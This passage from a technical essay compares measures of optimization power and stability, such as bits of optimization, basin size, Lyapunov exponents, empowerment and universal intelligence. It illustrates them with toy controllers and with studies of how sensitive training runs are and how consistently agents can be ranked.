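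Scherlis and Belrose's "volume hypothesis" is that training generalizes well mostly because simple functions occupy more of weight space, so training tends to find them. Their results are consistent with the hypothesis but don't confirm any particular version of it. If the hypothesis is true, ordinary training succeeds partly by finding solutions that need few bits, much as reinforcement learning in *RL's Razor* found solutions close to the original model.

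### How tiny changes affect a training run

Dynamical measures apply to training if the weights are the state and each update is a time step. In the one-weight example, gradient descent with learning rate η (the size of its steps) multiplies the error in k by 1 − 2η at each step. At η = 1/4 the error halves, so the Lyapunov exponent is −1 bit per step. If η is above 1, the error grows and k does not converge.

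Training usually estimates the slope of the loss from a random batch of examples at each step. *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* (2025) presents a theorem that, under this procedure, a typical point where the loss is as low as possible is locally stable if its exponent is negative and unstable if the exponent is positive.

Networks can learn fast even when the exponent is positive early in a run. In *Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks*, Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa (2025) trained copies of small networks to recognize handwritten digits, with initial weights that differed by at most 10⁻⁸. At an unusually large learning rate of 10, the distance between copies grew exponentially for about 30 passes through the data. The average exponent was 0.68 nats per pass, so the distance nearly doubled with each pass. The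 networks reached 90% accuracy soonest at a learning rate of about 7.5, close to the rate at which practically every starting point began to show this growth, but they learned nothing useful at much larger rates.

In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) partly trained image classifiers at standard settings. They copied each network, changed the copy slightly, and trained both on identical data in the same order. They then measured how far the loss rose along the straight line between the two sets of final weights. A large rise, or high "barrier", means that the runs ended in different low-loss regions.

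Changing a single weight at the start of training was enough to produce a barrier. The same changes had much less effect after only 0.5% of training, and by the halfway point only very large changes produced a barrier. The distance between the runs did not grow exponentially over training as a whole, so no single exponent describes its growth. Realigning the neurons did not remove the barriers, which suggests that the networks had learned different functions rather than the same function with its neurons in a different order.

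Pretrained networks were generally far more stable during fine-tuning, but longer pretraining sometimes made language models less stable. In the fine-tuned language models, the distance between the final weights was only weakly related to the height of the barrier.

Distances between weights may therefore miss how the networks behave, which matters most. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, compared predictions instead. They trained a language model with 77 million parameters, made a change of relative size 10⁻⁵ partway through, and continued training both the changed and unchanged versions on the same data. Two hundred steps after a change at step 2,000, the two models disagreed about the most likely next token 35.7% of the time. On a test of physical common sense, 28 of 200 answers changed, but accuracy stayed at 56%.

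The loss barely moved because most of the predictions that changed were ones where the top two choices were nearly tied, so switching to the second added little loss. A change at step 2,000 led to about 27% disagreement after 1,000 further steps, compared with 1–1.5% for a change at step 4,000. Changing only Adam's record of past gradients had about as much effect as changing the weights, so the state of a training process has to include the optimizer's memory. The effects were smaller in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, with 2.3% disagreement after 200 steps.

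After the change at step 2,000, the KL divergence between the two runs reached roughly 0.2 nats, about twenty times the cutoff that Scherlis and Belrose used for Pythia 31M. If Pythia's training is similarly sensitive, a slightly different run would have produced an equally good model outside that cutoff. Many of the 1.2 billion bits would then reflect the details of one run rather than an outcome that training reliably produces.

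Liu and colleagues suppressed the sensitivity by damping the updates at the most sensitive times. This made training more repeatable, with disagreement falling to 0.83%, but it also raised the validation loss by 0.11 nats.

Comparing training runs that start from different random weights shows how much of the final behavior training determines. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured the KL divergence between such runs for Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters. The runs became more alike until about step 256, while the models were learning how common each word is. They then grew apart until about step 2,000 as the models began to use context, although all of them were still getting better at prediction. (Pretraining loss in bits measures how well a model predicts text, not how strongly it steers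 anything.) After that, runs of the larger models slowly became more alike again, while runs of the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started. The runs agreed most on frequent words and least on rare ones.

Whether training counts as stable therefore depends on the target. *Training instability in deep learning follows low-dimensional dynamical principles* (2026) defines a run as stable if its performance returns to its earlier level within a limited time after a disturbance. This resembles a basin measure whose target is a level of performance. The runs that Liu and colleagues disturbed would count as stable by this definition, even though many of the models' predictions changed.

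In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) found a similar split in reinforcement learning. They rewarded a small language model for solving arithmetic puzzles and measured how often it admitted failure when it got one wrong. Admitting failure didn't affect the reward. In one test, they changed only how the computer grouped its calculations, which alters rounding errors. Across six such variations, the model solved between 33% and 46% of the puzzles but admitted between 19% and 85% of its failures. Repeating a run with identical settings reproduced it exactly.

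The same happened with a harmless phrase, "Thanks for the question". When nothing in the training data determined when to say it, its final frequency ranged from 0 to 90% across runs, but when a marker in the prompt did, 19 of 20 runs still followed the rule perfectly at the end of training.

To make admissions of failure more consistent, Feng and colleagues penalized the model for drifting from its original behavior on failed answers. This greatly reduced the differences between runs. It also lowered the share of puzzles the small model solved, although a 7-billion-parameter model solved slightly more.

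## Do the measures rank agents in the same order?

For the four controllers, they do not. The table collects their scores from earlier sections, with starting positions spread evenly from −1 to 1.

| Controller | Long-run bits | Basin for zero | Exponent, bits per step | Controllable set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 100% | −∞ | −1 to 1 |
| B | 4 | 100% | −1 | −1 to 1 |
| C | 1 | 25% | −∞ | −1 to 1 |
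| D | 1 | 0% | −1 | −1 to 1 |

B beats C on bits and basin size because it succeeds from four times as many starts. C beats B on the exponent, where lower is better, because it removes a small error immediately. All four agents tie on controllability and empowerment because they have the same push limit and the same unstable position. D scores below B only on bits and on the size of the basin for zero, both of which depend on the goal.

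Of the six pairs of the four controllers, bits and exponents rank only one in the same order, with A above D. They rank B and C in opposite orders. In each of the other four pairs, one of the two measures gives a tie.

### Narrowing the range of starts

An exponent at an attractor describes how small errors grow or shrink, whereas the bits in the table are averages over starting positions up to 1 away from zero. Suppose instead that the position starts within 1/4 of zero and we score it after one step, with the same reference distribution and floor of 1/16.

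A and C send every such start to zero and score 4 bits. B halves each distance, leaving the positions spread evenly within 1/8 of zero. Half of them are within the floor and score 4 bits, and the rest average 3.44, so B scores 3.72. A and C now tie for first with B behind them, the same order the exponents give.

| Starting positions | Time of scoring | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | One step | 2.68 | 2.05 | 1.11 | 1.62 |
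| −1 to 1 | Long run | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| −1/4 to 1/4 | One step | 4 | 3.72 | 4 | 2.07 |
| −1/4 to 1/4 | Long run | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

With the wide range of starts, B scores more bits than C at both times, just as it scores higher on basin size. With the narrow range, C is ahead after one step, but B later catches up. So the starting distribution determines whether bits rank B and C in the same order as basin size or as exponents, though the match with exponents disappears if we measure too late. D scores below B in every row, even though they have the same exponent.

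*Bounding the first exit from the basin* describes a similar division of labor, with exponents for small disturbances and basin size for large ones.

### The argument for a single scale

Someone who hopes for a single scale of optimization power could reply that these comparisons are unfair, because each measure answers a slightly different question. Two thermometers also disagree if they are in different rooms. The argument would be:

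1. The agents have the same goal, given by one ordering of the states.
2. One reference distribution describes what would happen without them.
3. They face the same starting states and disturbances.
4. The observer scores them all after the same time.
5. The measures count what each agent achieves, not what it could achieve.
6. Therefore, all the measures put the agents in the same order.

The comparison needs a fixed goal. If positions near 0.5 were ranked highest, for instance, D would come ahead of A on bits. An exponent doesn't change with the goal, so it can at best rank agents already known to be heading for the goal.

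If the ordering of outcomes is fixed and each agent's outcome is certain, changing the reference distribution can't reverse the ranking of two agents. Suppose agent 1 gets a better outcome than agent 2. Every outcome at least as good as agent 1's is then also at least as good as agent 2's, so the set of such outcomes for agent 1 can't be more probable than the set for agent 2. Agent 1 therefore scores at least as many bits under any reference distribution. The choice of distribution can still change the size of the gap, or close it entirely by giving zero probability to the outcomes that are at least as good as agent 2's but worse than agent 1's.

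This result supports a single scale less than it seems to. When outcomes are certain, ranking agents by bits only reproduces the ordering that somebody supplied at the start. The bits add distances between agents, but unlike the ordering, those distances depend on the reference distribution.

When outcomes are uncertain, changing the reference distribution can reverse a ranking. If the reference positions range from −1 to 1, C and D tie at 1 bit in the long run. If they range from −4 to 4, as uncontrolled positions do after two steps, C averages 1.5 bits and D scores 3. If they range only from −1/2 to 1/2, C averages 0.75 bits and D scores 0.

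Such reversals can't place A or B below C or D. An agent can't rank below another under any reference distribution if, for every level of the ordering, it is at least as likely as the other to reach that level or higher. In the long run, A and B each meet this condition against both C and D.

### Disturbances, time and ability

How systems rank on robustness can depend on which disturbances are tested. *How to find simple nonlocal stability and resilience measures* (2017) compares three systems that respond identically to tiny pushes but differ greatly in how well they withstand larger ones. Basin size alone would rank one of them as the least stable, although another is easier to knock out of its basin because its resting point is closer to the edge.

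The basins of A's and D's own attractors both run from −1 to 1, but A rests at 0 and D rests at 0.5. A push of 0.6 toward 1 moves D to 1.1, outside its basin, and it can't return. The same push moves A only to 0.6, so it recovers.

An agent's score can also depend on the other agents it is tested with. In a cooperation game studied in *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one agent followed a fixed rule that responded to a public signal produced by the others. The mutual information between its observations and its actions averaged 0.88 bits, but ranged from 0.004 to 1 bit across random seeds. Agents that always took the same action scored exactly 0, so with some partners the responsive agent was hardly distinguishable from one that ignored the others.

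Changing only when we score the agents can reverse their order. Suppose we score each agent by the percentage of starting positions between −1 and 1 that have led to a position within 1/16 of zero. After one step, C scores 25% and B scores 12.5%, but after five steps B scores much higher than C.

The time between disturbances also matters. *Bounding the first exit from the basin* defines an "independence time". If disturbances are further apart than this, their frequency and the basin stability are enough to calculate the chance of leaving the basin. If they are closer together, the speed of recovery matters too. For example, suppose A and B have basins of the same size and are both resting at zero when a push moves them to 0.9. A second push of 0.9 follows four steps later. By then A is back at zero, so it recovers from the second push too. B has only returned to 0.15, so the second push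 moves it to 1.05 and it never recovers.

The distinction between what an agent achieves and what it could achieve matters for language models as well as controllers. Everitt and colleagues tested how well models could build a specified arrangement of blocks, first as a separate exercise and then as part of a larger task. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at the separate exercise but no better than the other models at the larger task. They ranked lower on goal-directedness, which compares performance with ability, because they left more of their ability unused.

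The five premises don't imply the conclusion. C and D can meet all five, and which of them is better still depends on how much it matters to be farther from zero. The steady agent and the gambler, which expected utility and bits rank in opposite orders, are another counterexample. The argument also needs the premise that either outcomes are certain or everyone agrees how much better each outcome is than the next.

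### Agents with different goals

If agents have different goals, changing the reference distribution can reverse their ranking even when every outcome is certain. Suppose A aims for 0, D aims for 0.5, and both succeed. If an uncontrolled position falls within 1/16 of 0 with probability 1/8, and within 1/16 of 0.5 with probability 1/32, A scores 3 bits and D scores 5. If the two probabilities are swapped, A scores 5 bits and D scores 3.

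One response is to test every agent on many goals and average the results. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a very general version of this in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). Their environments include every computable rule that turns an agent's actions into observations and rewards, so each environment brings its own goal. The intelligence of a policy π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) V(π, ν), summed over all environments ν

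V(π, ν) is the policy's expected total reward in environment ν, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. K(ν) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, so simple environments count the most.

The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, which in the theory is set by choosing a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program. The choice matters fairly little for Kolmogorov complexity itself, because changing the machine changes every length by at most a fixed number of bits. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proved that it matters much more for the intelligence scores.

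For example, in one of their constructions, the first action determines all later rewards. One action brings a reward of 1 forever, and any other brings 0 forever. On a suitable machine, the program for this environment is so short that the environment gets 99.9% of the total weight. Every policy that starts with the right action then scores above 0.999, and every other policy scores below 0.001, however well it would have acted afterwards. On a different machine, most of the weight could go to an environment that rewards a different first action, which would reverse the ranking of two policies that start differently.

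Leike and Hutter apply this to AIXI, a theoretical agent that has the highest possible score on whichever machine defines it. On another machine, its score can be arbitrarily close to 0 while other policies score close to 1. Any computable policy, even one that does nothing, can also score arbitrarily close to the maximum on some machine. They show this by giving most of the weight to an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows the chosen policy, but never gives any reward again once it deviates.

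The limit on how much program lengths can change doesn't prevent this, because an environment's weight halves with each extra bit. Ten extra bits reduce it by a factor of about 1,000. A machine built to favor one policy may need no more than ten extra bits to run the programs of an ordinary machine.

Leaving the environments unweighted doesn't help either. One policy then clearly beats another only if it does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter prove that no policy beats another in this sense, because where two policies first choose differently, each choice has some environment that rewards it forever and punishes the other.

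*Universal Intelligence* had already acknowledged that relative scores can change with the machine, but it reported that the order of some simple agents changed little from one natural machine to another. Leike and Hutter agree that their rigged machines are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Markus Müller looked for a way to weight machines by how easily they can simulate one another and found that the weights he wanted do not exist. One could instead require a short translation to and from some trusted machine, but somebody would have to choose that machine. This requirement would also allow a machine rigged in favor of doing nothing, because that policy is so easy to describe.

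Another suggestion is to choose weights that give an agent acting at random a score of 1/2. Pairing every environment with an equally weighted copy whose rewards are reversed would do this, and would also cancel the example in which the first action decides everything. But someone would still have to choose each pair's weight.

*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) also objects that the few environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less determine almost the entire score, even though almost all environments are more complex than that. The paper proposes comparing agents directly instead of giving each a number, and acknowledges that its methods are harder to compute than Legg and Hutter's measure.

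Leike and Hutter's results concern the worst choices of machine, so they leave open whether any sensible choice would change the ranking of two real agents. They do show that a ranking across all goals depends partly on how the goals are weighted. Averaging scores over a list of benchmark tasks also involves choosing weights.

### Several measures on the same agents

The measures could still agree in practice if agents that score high on one tend to score high on the others, but few studies have tested this.

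In *Evaluating Agents without Rewards*, Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020) calculated three information measures for seven agents in three Atari games, and for five of those agents in Minecraft. One agent did nothing, one acted at random, and one learned from the game's reward. The other four used two methods that reward exploration, each with and without the game's reward. The researchers recorded about two billion frames, shrank each to 8 by 8 pixels with four levels of brightness, and counted how often each action led from one image to another.

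Input entropy measures how varied the images were. Information gain measures how much the agent's experience revealed about which images can follow which. Empowerment here means effective empowerment over one step, from an action to the next image.

Across all 26 combinations of agent and game, input entropy and information gain had a correlation of 0.95. Empowerment had a correlation of 0.66 with input entropy and 0.55 with information gain. All three measures correlated less with the game's reward than with each other, at 0.54 for input entropy, 0.49 for information gain and 0.41 for empowerment.

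These are ordinary (Pearson) correlations, and they include the agent that did nothing, which came last or joint last on every measure. So any two measures that separate acting from not acting will seem to agree. The next table leaves that agent out and gives the Spearman rank correlations within each game, calculated from the paper's published scores.

| Game | Agents | Input entropy and information gain | Input entropy and empowerment | Empowerment and reward |
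|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 6 | 1.00 | −0.03 | −0.37 |
| Seaquest | 6 | 0.94 | −0.83 | 0.60 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 6 | 0.66 | 0.14 | −0.26 |
| Minecraft | 4 | 1.00 | −0.80 | −0.32 |

Input entropy and information gain still rank the agents in much the same order, but empowerment ranks them differently, and in Seaquest it nearly reverses the order. Each figure is very rough because there are so few agents. Two unrelated measures of six agents would have a correlation of at least 0.83, positive or negative, about 6% of the time. Still, the table doesn't support the idea that the three measures share a scale. In Breakout, the agent that acted at random had the highest empowerment, much as the random pusher did in the doubling example.

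For language models, the best evidence of a stable ranking comes from Everitt and colleagues. They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in the spring of 2025. Besides building the tallest tower, the models had to divide blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In a harder version, a fifth of their actions went wrong at random and passages from Wikipedia interrupted them. A fourth task combined all these demands.

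The models ranked in roughly the same order on goal-directedness across the four tasks. The researchers also tried two simpler measures of persistence, which were whether a model rebuilt a tower after it fell and how many times it measured a block when it could stop at any time. Both measures gave similar orders, except that the Gemini models were out of place on the first and Gemini 1.5 Flash was out of place on the second.

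This is encouraging, but the main results rely on charts instead of rank correlations, and every task involved stacking blocks. The result for repeated measuring also depends on using the median, since the trend is much weaker in the mean, probably because some of the less capable models got stuck repeating the same action.

Two scores can also disagree about one model. Arghal and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-20B mazes with two equally short routes to the goal, one of which passed a useless key. The model chose an optimal move 76.0% of the time, up from 74.3% in the same mazes without the key, but it reached the goal in 71.4% of runs, down from 75.5%. These differences are small and may be due to chance. Other scores agreed better, since in the ordinary mazes the randomness of the moves and their distance from the best policy both rose as the share of optimal moves fell.

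None of these comparisons includes a dynamical measure. Young and Pugeault reported reward and exponents for their two versions of Dreamer V3, and the version with the higher reward had the lower exponent on only three of seven tasks. Song and colleagues compared effective empowerment with reward in language-model agents. Each of these studies compares a measure from one family with reward, not with one from the other family.

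Shah and Tiomkin come closest to comparing the two families, but they scored their agents by height. They did not calculate the empowerment of the agents motivated by Lyapunov exponents, or the exponents of those motivated by empowerment.

In a box whose walls absorb half of a ball's speed, an agent that maximized the sum of its positive open-loop exponents kept the ball away from the walls. Earlier researchers had found that agents maximizing empowerment also prefer the middle of a space. The first agent avoids the walls because hitting one shrinks small differences between trajectories, while empowerment-maximizing agents prefer the middle because they can reach more places from there. Maximizing either measure can therefore lead an agent to the same states, but this doesn't show that the two measures would rank different agents in the same order.

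No study appears to score the same trained agents on measures from both families and report how well the rankings agree. Researchers could start with simulated walkers and pendulums, which are practical because they can be restarted from any state. By running each policy from displaced states, they could measure both the exponents and the share of disturbances from which the policy recovers. They could estimate the bits by running a baseline policy, at least for low scores. They would need to repeat the comparison for small and large disturbances, because B and C swapped ranks when only the range of starting states changed.
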